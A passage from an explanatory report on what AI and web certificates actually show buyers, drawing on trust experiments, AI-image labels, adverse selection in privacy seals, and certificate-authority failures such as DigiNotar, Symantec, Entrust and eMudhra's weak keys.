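In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany about their trust in an online bank's advisor and how much of an imagined €100,000 inheritance they would let it invest. Three groups had an AI advisor called FinBot. One heard nothing about any checks. Another learned that TÜV, a German certification body best known for inspecting cars, had certified FinBot. The third learned that a mathematical proof guaranteed FinBot would work correctly. A fourth group had a certified human advisor.

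| Advisor | Trust (1 to 5) | How well people felt they understood the advisor (1 to 5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no information about checks | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, formally verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor investment differed significantly between the three versions of FinBot. If the checks had no effect, differences in mean investment at least this large would occur about 54% of the time. The question in the paper's subtitle, whether verification is "decisive for investment behavior", is based on the median, which was €15,000 higher for the verified FinBot. But a test based on the ranking of the amounts found no significant difference either. Many people chose round figures such as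 €50,000 or €80,000, so the median could have changed a lot if a few people had chosen differently.

The one clear effect was that people with the verified FinBot were more confident that they understood how it worked and what its limits were than people who heard nothing about checks. The researchers had not explained verification at length, and they did not test whether this confidence was justified. A certificate could plausibly encourage over-reading by making people feel they understand a product they know little about.

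Tausch and colleagues also told participants with the certified FinBot that certification did not ensure it functioned correctly, and those with the verified FinBot that the proof did not ensure appropriate processes. De Almeida and colleagues gave no such warning with their label, which might explain why it raised trust and the FinBot certificate did not. Testing this would require showing one group the same certificate without the warning.

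Participants cared much more about results. At the end of the experiment, half were told that the advisor had made 10% a year over five years, and half that it had lost 3% a year. Those told of gains trusted the advisor far more, even though the researchers had named market conditions as one reason for the outcome. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a company's summary of an experiment with 644 people, describes a similar pattern. Certification at first made people more trusting and less vigilant when they used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations, but the effect faded as they saw how reliable the system was.

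This is encouraging for products whose mistakes are easy to see. But a hospital might need months to discover that a chatbot gives poor advice about a rare disease, and until then its staff would have little besides the certificate to judge it by.

### Labels on AI-generated images

The best evidence that people over-read AI labels comes from social media, where platforms label some images as AI-generated. The label concerns only the image's origin, which doesn't determine whether the accompanying story is true.

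For *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) first discussed labels for AI-generated images with 18 people in five focus groups. Many liked the idea, and one said, "So you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not". The researchers then showed 24 posts to each of 1,354 people in the United States and the EU, and asked whether the claim in each post was true. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, with equal numbers of true and false claims in each half. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

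The labels helped a little with the posts they were meant for. When a false claim came with an AI-generated image, people correctly rejected it 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it didn't. But people in the groups with labels were less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI-generated images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels, although that difference only just reached statistical significance.

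*Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) reports that labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. People may simply be treating the label as a sign of falsehood, which would also reduce their belief in accurate posts that carry it. An experiment that includes only misleading AI-generated images cannot detect this side effect, because any drop in belief looks like a success when every labelled post is misleading.

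The increased belief in false claims with human-made images is harder to explain. People may have assumed that the platform would label anything false, and that an unlabeled post had therefore passed a check. Or the labels may have drawn their attention to AI and away from older kinds of deception. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest both explanations but did not test them, and they note that an earlier study of labels on headlines found no such effect.

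People seem to differ in how they interpret a missing label. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, with 846 people, those who had rated an AI system with the "trustworthy" label then trusted an unlabelled system less. The researchers had told them that this system "has not received a certification label", which few vendors would do. In Pfeuffer's study, people rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a yellow light. Buyers might therefore distrust a vendor that has never applied for a certificate if they notice that it has none, and otherwise give it the benefit of the doubt, but neither reaction is based on information about the product.

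### Interviews with practitioners

People who work with AI also misread labels. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 practitioners, including software developers, engineers and managers, and showed them labels for two image-recognition models. The labels looked like the energy labels on washing machines and rated each model's energy use, speed, accuracy and robustness.

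"Robustness" on the label referred to how well a model handles images that someone has altered to fool it. One interviewee, a solution engineer at an IT company who used AI at work, thought it meant that the model "hallucinates very little", which is not the property the testers had measured. Others were unsure how the separate ratings combined into an overall score, or what a green rating meant for them. Some asked for a second page explaining the measurements.

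The head of an AI start-up said that once you knew the label, you no longer had to read the sources because "you just know how good [the models] are", but doubted whether such a label was reliable and preferred to test models personally. Experts may find labels useful for drawing up a shortlist but not for choosing which model to buy.

Fischer and colleagues recruited 16 volunteers through mailing lists and social media, five of whom had worked with at least one of the researchers. The sample is too small and too closely connected to the researchers to show how common these mistakes are. The labels also covered efficiency and accuracy rather than safety, and a safety certificate could be easier or harder to understand.

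### ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

Professional buyers could make a more expensive mistake by taking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that a product complies with the EU AI Act. The certificate covers an organisation's management system, while the Act sets requirements for each high-risk product. The two are easy to confuse because both involve managing risks and keeping records. Larkfield could leave its applicant-ranking tool, the product the Act treats as high-risk, out of the certificate's scope. A hospital that accepted the certificate as evidence of the tool's compliance would then be wrong about both what was assessed and whether the tool was covered.

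Public evidence of how often buyers misread the scope of AI certificates is hard to find. Sellers' claims that could mislead them are easier to document. For example, MasterControl and Jitterbit both mentioned their certificates in connection with regulations, though not with the AI Act. These statements show what buyers read but not how they understood it, and a compliance officer may well not have been misled.

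Many of the warnings about misreading AI certificates come from companies that would profit if buyers took the warnings seriously. Aguardic, which sells compliance software, correctly explained how buyers can misread the phrase "in alignment with", but its explanation is not evidence that they often do.

Academic researchers have less commercial interest, but they too have mostly offered warnings. *Position* (2025) warns that users looking for guaranteed protection may mistake certified robustness for security. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee about how a model behaves when someone tampers with its input within set limits, but real attackers need not stay within those limits. The argument is sound, but it does not establish how many users have made this mistake.

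De Almeida and colleagues, like Pfeuffer, linked the labels in their experiments to criteria from the European Commission's expert group. Participants could easily have made a similar mistake and thought that a product with a good label complied with EU law, but the researchers did not ask them about this.

### Yes-or-no questions in procurement

A purchasing questionnaire can produce much the same error even if everyone involved understands certificates. Suppose the hospital asks Larkfield and a rival whether they have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and gives a point for each "yes". Larkfield's certificate covers only its applicant-ranking tool. The rival has no certificate, but an outside laboratory has tested its chatbot on medical questions. Larkfield gets the point, and the committee that sees the scores may never learn what the certificate covered.

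The hospital could avoid this by using the question only to decide which documents to request, and then reading the scope statement before choosing a vendor. How often buyers read the scope statement first would be a better measure of the problem than the wording of their questionnaires, but there seem to be no published figures on it.

Tausch and colleagues recommend studying professionals, such as people who buy robo-advisors for banks, because their expertise might make them respond differently from consumers. Professionals could be better at judging what a certificate is worth. They also have a reason to accept one too readily, since a certificate on file makes the purchase easier to defend if the product later fails.

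### Over-reading and inattention

Among ordinary users who look at a label, the evidence on AI labels resembles the evidence on the padlock more than that on the EV display. People in the image study treated a label about an image's origin as a sign that the claim beside it was false. A 1999 study by Houston and Taylor, which Tausch and colleagues cite, found an error even closer to over-reading an AI certificate. It reported that online shoppers who saw the accounting profession's WebTrust seal expected better products, although the seal covered only a shop's business and security practices.

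Inattention is harder to assess because most experimenters introduced the label before asking about the product beside it. In everyday use, people may overlook it. Many participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups had not noticed AI labels on platforms that already used them. Even in Fischer and colleagues' interviews, where the label was the subject of the conversation, several practitioners missed the colour coding of its icons until they saw a second label. Inattention could also explain the robo-advisor result, but participants may instead have read about the certificate and decided it didn't matter.

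For professional buyers, the evidence is too thin to favour either pattern. The labels in the experiments also lacked most of what makes a real certificate narrow, including an expiry date, a list of covered products and a description of how thorough the audit was. A more useful study would give procurement staff a genuine ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and ask whether it covers a particular chatbot, whether anyone tested that chatbot, and whether the certificate would still apply after the vendor changed the underlying model.

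## How much a narrow certificate should change a buyer's estimate

A hospital that has read Larkfield's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate correctly knows that the auditor did not test the chatbot's medical advice. It may still wonder whether a company that passed the audit is less likely than others to sell a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. This is not over-reading, because the hospital is using the certificate only as indirect evidence about the advice. The strength of that evidence depends on which vendors obtain certificates.

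### The formula

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives, tells the hospital how far to change its estimate:

**Odds of a flaw given a certificate = prior odds of a flaw × P(certificate | flaw) ÷ P(certificate | no flaw)**

The prior odds are the hospital's estimate before it learns about the certificate. If 100 of 1,000 vendors have a serious flaw outside the certificate's scope, the odds are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. P(certificate | flaw) is the share of flawed vendors that hold the certificate, and P(certificate | no flaw) is the share of the other vendors that hold it. Dividing the first share by the second gives the likelihood ratio. A ratio below 1 lowers the hospital's estimate of the risk, a ratio above 1 raises it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

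The table applies the formula to the 1,000 vendors, using invented certification rates.

| Who gets certified | Flawed vendors certified | Sound vendors certified | Likelihood ratio | Risk if certified | Risk if not certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the same rate | 50 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Sound vendors more often | 40 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 0.67 | about 7% | about 14% |
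| Flawed vendors more often | 80 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 2 | about 18% | about 4% |

Suppose sound vendors get certified more often than flawed ones, so that 580 vendors hold the certificate and 40 of them, about 7%, are flawed. The formula gives the same answer, because odds of 1 to 9 multiplied by two thirds are 2 to 27, a probability of 2 in 29.

Even in this favourable case, the certificate falls far short of showing that the chatbot is safe. To cut the risk from 10% to 1%, sound vendors would have to be 11 times as likely as flawed ones to hold the certificate. An auditor could hardly exclude flawed vendors that effectively without looking for the flaw. A direct test of the chatbot could more easily achieve a similar reduction. If 90% of sound chatbots and 10% of flawed ones passed the test, a pass would cut the risk to just over 1%.

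Larkfield may hold several certificates, but a company with a good compliance department tends to obtain all of them, so once the hospital knows about one, the others add little information. Multiplying their ratios together would therefore lower the hospital's estimate too far. With three certificates at a ratio of 0.67 each, it would reduce the estimated risk to about 3%.

The formula can also be used to judge the trust experiments described earlier. Tausch and colleagues found that a certificate barely changed people's trust in a robo-advisor, which would be the right reaction if the ratio were close to 1.

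### Security seals that made little difference

Some security companies scan websites for vulnerabilities and sell a seal to those that pass. In *Clubbing Seals*, Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues compared 2,238 websites with such seals to 2,238 without them that were similar in type and popularity. They looked for nine signs of good or bad security practice that an outsider can observe, such as settings that stop malicious scripts from reading a user's cookies. Only three differed significantly between the groups. One favoured the sites with seals and two favoured the sites without, so the researchers concluded there was no systematic difference.

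They also found a likely reason. They built an online shop with 12 known vulnerabilities and had eight seal providers examine it. None found even half of the vulnerabilities they could have been expected to find, and two found none. An examiner who misses most flaws, even those within the seal's scope, will pass flawed and sound sites at nearly the same rate.

In a separate test, the researchers got permission from the owners of nine sites with seals, spent up to a day attacking each site, and found severe vulnerabilities in seven. A seal therefore doesn't guarantee that a site is secure. But the researchers did not attack any sites without seals, so the test can't show whether sites with seals were more or less secure than the rest.

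### Adverse selection

Flawed vendors could be more likely than sound ones to hold a certificate because of adverse selection. Adverse selection happens when the people keenest to take part in a deal are those with the most to hide from the other side. For instance, bad drivers may want more car insurance than good drivers.

A vendor that hospitals already trust gains little from a certificate, but one with a poor product may gain a lot, and it can apply safely if the auditor won't examine the product. Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that certifiers also have little short-term reason to be strict, since they are often paid for each certificate they issue and get nothing for turning an applicant away.

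If buyers understood all this, they would ignore the certificate and poor vendors would stop paying for it. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) suggests two reasons why such certificates survive anyway. Some users may be naive, and others may learn slowly and still trust a seal because good companies held it first. Over-reading a certificate therefore misleads individual buyers and also makes the certificate more valuable to the vendors who least deserve it.

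### Edelman's study of TRUSTe

Edelman tested for adverse selection among websites with the privacy seal from TRUSTe, the company the FTC later accused of skipping its annual reviews. He judged the sites' trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in each web form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan them for spyware.

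Edelman matched these ratings to TRUSTe's membership list and to about half a million of the most popular websites, as ranked by a large American internet provider. Of the 924 TRUSTe-certified sites in this group, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. The likelihood ratio was about 2.2, slightly worse than in the invented case where flawed vendors get certified more often. Most certified sites were still fine, but a user who knew only that a site had the seal should have trusted it a little less.

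TRUSTe's membership also seems to have got worse over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was rated untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. This fits the idea that early members built a reputation that later ones exploited. However, Edelman had no record of how sites had behaved earlier, so he judged the early members by their ratings at the time of his study.

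A rival privacy seal, BBBOnLine, did better. Three of the 287 sites that held it, about 1%, were untrustworthy, although with so few sites the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail than TRUSTe, which relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. But the stricter process was slow and attracted few members, and BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new applicants.

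TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. These figures show that TRUSTe did some checking, but not that the sites that passed were better than those that never applied.

TRUSTe also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. The comparison would still be fair if SiteAdvisor was equally harsh on every site, but not if it was harsher on sites with sign-up forms and downloads. Those sites give its software more to find fault with and may also be more likely to want a privacy seal. Edelman checked this by comparing only sites that had such features, and found that the link between the seal and untrustworthiness was weaker but still statistically significant.

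SiteAdvisor measured something different from what TRUSTe certified. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. The study is therefore weaker evidence that TRUSTe failed to apply its own criteria, but better evidence about flaws outside a certificate's scope. Users had little chance of working out that scope. One reader replied to TRUSTe's post that the seal apparently didn't cover software, and that the website never mentioned this limit.

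TRUSTe's public list also contained mistakes. TRUSTe said it had never certified FunWebProducts, one of the four sites Edelman had criticised by name. Edelman answered that at least six near-identical sites had apparently been listed by mistake too, some for 17 months or longer. Even if all seven were among his 50 untrustworthy sites, removing them would leave 43 out of 917, or 4.7%, still nearly twice the rate for uncertified sites.

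The choice of sites matters more, because the 5.4% figure covers only members popular enough to appear in the internet provider's ranking. For TRUSTe's whole list, the figure was 3.4%. That is closer to the 2.5% for uncertified sites, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 2.5% covers only popular sites. The study is good evidence that TRUSTe's seal was not a reason to trust a site more, but the claim that certified sites were "more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy" may not hold across its whole membership.

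### Certificates as evidence of general care

A certificate can also be a good sign about things the auditor never examined. The argument comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which explains how a qualification could help employers identify productive workers even if studying for it taught them nothing. This works if getting the qualification takes less effort or money for productive people than for others.

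Suppose an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate brings a vendor $100,000 in extra profit. A careful vendor already keeps good records and investigates incidents, so getting certified costs it only $60,000. A careless vendor has to start from nothing and would spend $120,000, so only the careful vendor applies. If careful vendors also test their chatbots better, the hospital can reasonably trust the certified vendor's medical advice more, even though the auditor never examined that advice.

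The argument depends on those costs, because both vendors will apply if a consultant can produce the paperwork for either at the same low price. Both will also apply if the certificate becomes valuable enough. At $150,000 in extra profit, the careless vendor can afford it too, and over-reading could push the value that high. Spence also notes that a characteristic may be a signal for some types of job and not for others. A vendor that can document its processes cheaply may be good at paperwork but no better than its rivals at medicine.

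King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, apply Spence's argument to ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management. They separate three things a certificate might show: that a company has a working management system, that it is improving, or that it already performs better than others. A hospital choosing a chatbot cares most about performance, which of the three is furthest from what a management-system auditor checks.

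Research on ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, gives some idea of how far a company's care extends beyond the scope of its certificate. The standard covers the quality of products and services, so workplace injuries are a useful test of care outside that scope. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. Injury rates fell slightly among the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. *From Quality Control to Labor Protection*, which covers 92 countries from 1993 to 2012, links a 1% increase in a country's ISO 9001 certificates to 0.04% fewer workplace injuries. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of companies, because countries with more certificates may differ in many other ways.

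Both results support the argument, but the effects are small. The connection could be even weaker for AI. Poor working practices can cause both faulty goods and injuries, whereas a vendor can follow its AI management procedures and still build on a model that performs poorly on rare diseases.

### The data that would settle it for AI

To estimate the ratio for AI certificates, a researcher would need a list of certified vendors and a comparison group of uncertified ones with similar products, sizes and customers. The researcher would then test both groups for a flaw outside the certificate's scope. For medical chatbots, this could mean asking every product the same questions and having doctors grade the answers without knowing which vendors were certified. The study would need roughly 300 vendors in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between flaw rates of 7% and 14%.

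Insurance claims could be a cheaper source of evidence. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites claims data for Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that certifies basic protection against cyberattacks. Organisations with the certificate made 80% fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy. Clark, the minister for cyber security, said in a speech that October, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, that certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim, and that this proved the scheme improved security.

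It doesn't quite prove that, because, as Pye Tait Consulting recognise, organisations that care about security may be more likely to get certified in the first place. This matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to promote the scheme, but much less to an insurer or a buyer, who only needs to know whether certified organisations have fewer problems, whatever the reason. But cyberattacks are what Cyber Essentials is meant to prevent, so even these figures provide little evidence about flaws outside a certificate's scope.

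It is unclear whether anyone has made a similar comparison for AI vendors, and the records that would make it easy are mostly missing. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures, and that voluntary efforts such as the AI Incident Database don't cover enough of them. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Those reports could eventually supply some of the data if researchers can link them to vendors' certificates.

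Until then, the hospital has to guess the ratio. If it starts from a 10% risk and considers anything between 0.67 and 2 plausible, its estimate for a certified vendor will be between 7% and 18%. For a chatbot that advises patients, even 7% is high enough to justify testing the product before buying it.

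## Failures of certificate authorities and the browsers' response

A hospital that lowers its estimate of Larkfield's risk because of a certificate assumes that the certifier did the audit properly. Web users make the same assumption about certificate authorities (CAs), mostly without knowing it, and some CAs have failed them badly.

Browser makers require CAs to have regular audits, usually under WebTrust, a set of criteria that accountants apply. Some CAs, mostly in Europe, use parallel standards from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (PKI Consortium, 2013). A CA that passes a WebTrust audit can display a seal, while one that passes an ETSI audit goes on an official list. Auditors had examined all four CAs described below.

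### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into its network and used it to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for google.com. Anyone who held that certificate and controlled part of a network could pose as Gmail and collect passwords, and most users would still have seen a padlock.

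DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July. It revoked the false certificates it could find but missed the one for Google, and it did not warn the browser makers. The failure became public in late August, after a user in Iran asked on a Google help forum why Chrome showed a warning on Gmail. Chrome had detected the false certificate because Google had built the correct keys for its own sites into the browser. Most other websites had no such protection. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that the false certificate had reached about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all of them in Iran.

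PricewaterhouseCoopers had audited DigiNotar against the ETSI standard TS 101 456. The PKI Consortium describes it as a standard for qualified certificates under an EU directive on electronic signatures, so ETSI had not written it for the web certificates that the intruder forged. Fox-IT also found faults that any thorough audit should have caught, such as a weak password, outdated software on public servers and no antivirus protection on the machines it examined.

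Google, Microsoft and Mozilla began removing DigiNotar from their root stores within days of the forum post. The Dutch government asked them to exempt the certificates that DigiNotar had issued for the state. Mozilla agreed at first, then removed those too in early September, after the government itself had stopped trusting the company. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands so that public services could replace their certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt the same month.

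### Certificate Transparency

The user in Iran exposed DigiNotar partly by luck, because the victim happened to be using Google's browser to visit a Google site. Google's engineers then designed Certificate Transparency (CT) to make false certificates easier to find. It adds four steps to the issuing of a certificate:

1. The CA sends several public logs a precertificate, which has the same contents as the planned certificate but which browsers won't accept.
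2. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a dated promise to publish the entry, normally within 24 hours.
3. The CA adds the timestamps to the finished certificate and signs it.
4. The browser rejects the certificate unless it carries timestamps from enough logs that the browser recognises.

The operator of a log can't secretly delete an entry. The log's software computes a short fingerprint of every entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps combining the results until one fingerprint represents the whole log. Outsiders who kept an earlier fingerprint can check that the log has only grown since then.

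Certificate Transparency doesn't stop a certificate authority from issuing a false certificate. It helps only if somebody searches the logs. It also protects only software that requires timestamps from those logs, because an attacker who targets other software can keep the certificate out of them.

### Symantec, 2015 to 2018

In September 2015 Google found in the Certificate Transparency logs a precertificate for google.com that it had never requested. Thawte, a CA owned by Symantec, had issued it. Symantec said employees had created it as a test, and dismissed them. Symantec first reported 23 such test certificates, but Google's staff found more in the logs within minutes. Symantec eventually counted another 164 for other people's domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Its regular audits had missed these. Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from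 June 2016.

In January 2017, the researcher Andrew Ayer used the logs to find more than a hundred other certificates that Symantec should not have issued. Symantec traced them to CrossCert, a Korean company that checked applicants on its behalf. Google complained that Symantec had failed to properly supervise at least four outside companies that it allowed to trigger the issuing of certificates, and had not promptly disclosed problems it had evidence of.

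In March Google estimated that at least 30,000 certificates were affected. Symantec replied that the true figure was 127, that no users had been harmed, and that Google was exaggerating. Symantec was counting only the certificates it knew were wrong, while Google was counting every certificate whose checks it could no longer rely on. Nobody could tell which of the 30,000 were accurate, though most may well have been.

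Google could not remove Symantec as quickly as it had removed DigiNotar. By Google's count, Symantec had issued more than 30% of the web's valid certificates in 2015, and a sudden removal would have broken a large share of secure websites. Under Google's final plan, in April 2018 Chrome stopped accepting certificates Symantec had issued before June 2016, and it stopped accepting the rest that October. Google split them at June 2016 because Symantec had started logging every certificate then, so outsiders could at least inspect what it issued afterward.

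Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, which replaced customers' certificates with new ones from its own systems. Mozilla had also planned to finish removing trust in Symantec's old certificates in October 2018, but postponed this because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still used them.

### Entrust, 2024

Entrust, whose customers included banks and governments, lost the browsers' trust without any known break-in or forged certificate. In early 2024 it had to report that more than 26,000 of its EV certificates lacked a required web address. The omission put no user in danger, but Entrust kept issuing certificates with the fault for a time and resisted revoking them, arguing that revocation would hurt its customers without improving security.

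Unmitigated Risk's *CA Misissuance* explains that a CA may have to revoke certificates within 24 hours to five days, depending on the problem. In 2020, after revoking certificates late, Entrust promised to do better. Mozilla requires CAs to publish a report on each incident and lets anyone question them about it, which creates a public record of such promises. In 2024 Mozilla and outside critics used that record to show how many problems had built up at Entrust, which had passed its WebTrust audits throughout.

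In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, and it later set the cut-off at 11 November. Mozilla chose the end of that month. Certificates issued before the cut-off kept working until they expired, so site owners could replace them at the usual time. Google had forced Symantec's customers to replace valid certificates early because it doubted the checks behind them, whereas with Entrust it mainly doubted how the company would behave in future.

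Chrome applies the cut-off using the earliest log timestamp in a certificate rather than the issue date, which the CA writes itself. In 2016 Mozilla found that WoSign, a Chinese CA, was backdating certificates to get round an earlier deadline. A CA would need the help of whoever runs the log to backdate a log timestamp.

Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo the following year.

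### eMudhra's weak keys, 2026

eMudhra is an Indian company that issued web certificates under the brand emSign. On 30 April 2025 it held a key ceremony, a formal procedure for creating a CA's keys, to make keys for a batch of subordinate CAs. Eight of the resulting private keys were so weak that anyone could work them out from the public certificates.

The keys were of a type called P-384. The private key is a secret whole number, *k*, and the public key is a point on a curve, *Q*, which the CA's software calculates from a fixed starting point, *G*, that everybody knows:

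**Q = k × G**

Calculating the public key *Q* from the private key *k* is easy, but there is no known practical way to recover *k* from *Q* if *k* is a random number of about 116 digits. All eight of eMudhra's private keys were below 256, and one was 4. An attacker could calculate 1 × *G*, 2 × *G* and so on up to 255 × *G*, and see which result matched the public key in the certificate. *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security researcher Scott Helme did this on a laptop in less than a second.

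eMudhra blamed a script of its own. The script produced a second, weak set of keys during the ceremony, with labels that resembled those of the proper ones, and staff used the weak set to request certificates. In Krčmář's *eMudhra zneplatnila dalších osm mezilehlých certifikátů*, a report from the Czech site Root.cz, the cause is a bug that cut each private key down to a single byte. This fits the numbers, since one byte can hold only 256 values.

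Somebody could have caught the mistake within weeks. In May 2025 Sectigo noticed that the signatures on six of eMudhra's revocation lists, which name the certificates a CA has withdrawn, did not match the certificates of the subordinate CAs that should have signed them. eMudhra re-signed the lists with the weak keys, which did match, and closed the case as a process error. Generator Labs' *The eMudhra CA Keys Anyone Could Calculate* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells certificate monitoring, calls this an early warning. The mismatch meant that eMudhra had two sets of keys where it should have had one. Public incident reports make such clues available to everyone, but somebody still has to investigate them.

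Nobody found the weak keys until 17 October 2026, when a researcher known only as Wayne ran a check against a shared database of CAs. Wayne signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of the eight private keys and sent the signatures to eMudhra and the browser makers. The signatures proved that Wayne had the keys.

| Date (times in UTC) | Response |
|---|---|
| 17 October, 18:05 | Google receives the report |
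| 17 October, 19:45 | Chrome blocks the six keys used for web certificates |
| 17 October, 20:06 | Mozilla receives the report |
| 17 October, 22:59 | Firefox finishes blocking the certificates |
| 18 October, 09:38 | eMudhra has revoked all eight |
| 19 October | Apple blocks them on its devices; Sectigo revokes its own certificates for the same keys |
| 20 October | Microsoft blocks them; Mozilla removes the root above them from its list and makes the incident public |
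| 22 October | eMudhra announces that it will leave the web certificate business |
| 7 November | eMudhra revokes eight more subordinate CAs |
| 16 November | Chrome's cut-off for new certificates under eMudhra's other root |

Chrome blocked keys instead of listing individual certificates. If it had removed only eMudhra's root, browsers could still have traced a forged certificate back to one of Sectigo's roots, because Sectigo had cross-signed the eight subordinate CAs, meaning that it had issued extra certificates for the same keys. As Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains, a block on a key covers every certificate that shares it, and users didn't have to update or restart anything.

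Nobody can be sure that the keys went unused during the 18 months before the report. eMudhra found no sign of misuse. Google found no certificates in the CT logs from the six subordinate CAs that could issue web certificates, which is good evidence that nobody used those CAs to attack Chrome users. But an attacker could have shown an unlogged certificate to software that doesn't check for CT timestamps without leaving a trace.

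### eMudhra's other root

The subordinate CAs with weak keys were under a root called G3. eMudhra said that none of them had issued publicly trusted certificates to websites or users, according to the Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026). But other subordinate CAs under G3 had issued such certificates. When browser makers removed G3, about 30,000 customer certificates needed replacing, although nobody had found anything wrong with them.

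Moving to eMudhra's other root, G1, did not solve the problem for most of those customers. anoni.net's *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026) reports that eMudhra moved a group of American customers, with about 30,800 certificates, from G3 to G1 in October. On 7 November, eMudhra revoked eight more subordinate CAs from the same key ceremony, apparently including some that this group had just started using.

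These eight private keys had passed through the memory of an ordinary computer, outside the special hardware meant to protect them, so eMudhra could not show that it had followed its own published rules. The keys were not weak, and there is no evidence that anyone copied them. eMudhra gave "cessation of operation" as the reason for revoking them, and a commenter on Mozilla's bug tracker asked why the reason was not key compromise. eMudhra had not replied by 14 November.

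Google had already asked eMudhra how it handled its keys and was not satisfied with the answers. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* announced that Chrome would reject certificates under G1 if their earliest log timestamp was later than 16 November. Google put the burden of proof on the CA: it held that eMudhra had failed to prove that the danger was limited to the weak keys, but did not claim that anyone had compromised G1.

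Certificates that eMudhra had already issued under G1 would keep working in Chrome. Since a web certificate can now last at most 200 days, the last of them will expire by early June 2027. This kind of cut-off limits disruption for site owners, but it also leaves Chrome trusting any false certificate that the CA logged before the date. It suits a CA whose future conduct is in doubt, but browsers need to block known weak keys immediately.

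Firefox's source code contained the same cut-off as Chrome's. Microsoft went further and scheduled four eMudhra roots, including G1, for removal from its Edge browser on 16 November. A certificate that still worked in Chrome might therefore fail in Edge.

### Software outside browsers

Software other than browsers also relies on web certificates to download updates, take payments and exchange data, often with nobody watching. Many of these programs carry their own list of trusted roots and never check whether a CA has revoked a certificate further down the chain.

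*eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website by Dennis Jackson of Mozilla, provided test pages that used the compromised subordinate CAs. Chrome and Firefox had refused to open these pages since 17 October. Days later, Generator Labs showed on a standard Linux server that curl and Python, two tools that programmers use to fetch web pages, still connected to them without an error.

Each tool needed its own fix. Developers had to rebuild programs written in Go, because the code that checks certificates is part of the finished program. On Apple's computers, Safari was protected starting 19 October, but the version of curl that comes with macOS accepted the certificates until Apple released an update on 9 November.

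Mozilla removed the G3 root to protect people who use other companies' software. As Jackson explained in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Firefox users no longer needed the removal, but many other products copy Mozilla's list of roots and can't block a single subordinate CA. The removal meant that some websites would stop working in those products until their owners got new certificates. Dated distrust, which rejects only certificates issued after a set date, is harder for those products to copy. A program that doesn't read log timestamps can only rely on the issue date that the CA wrote, or keep or drop the whole root.

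Some software may never get the fix. Brian Fox of the security company Sonatype said in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026) that most organisations have no record of where their lists of trusted roots are. Old devices and forgotten programs could keep trusting the weak keys for years, because the original certificates for the subordinate CAs don't expire until April 2040. A hospital that files a copy of Larkfield's certificate and never checks it again has much the same problem.

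### What the auditors examined

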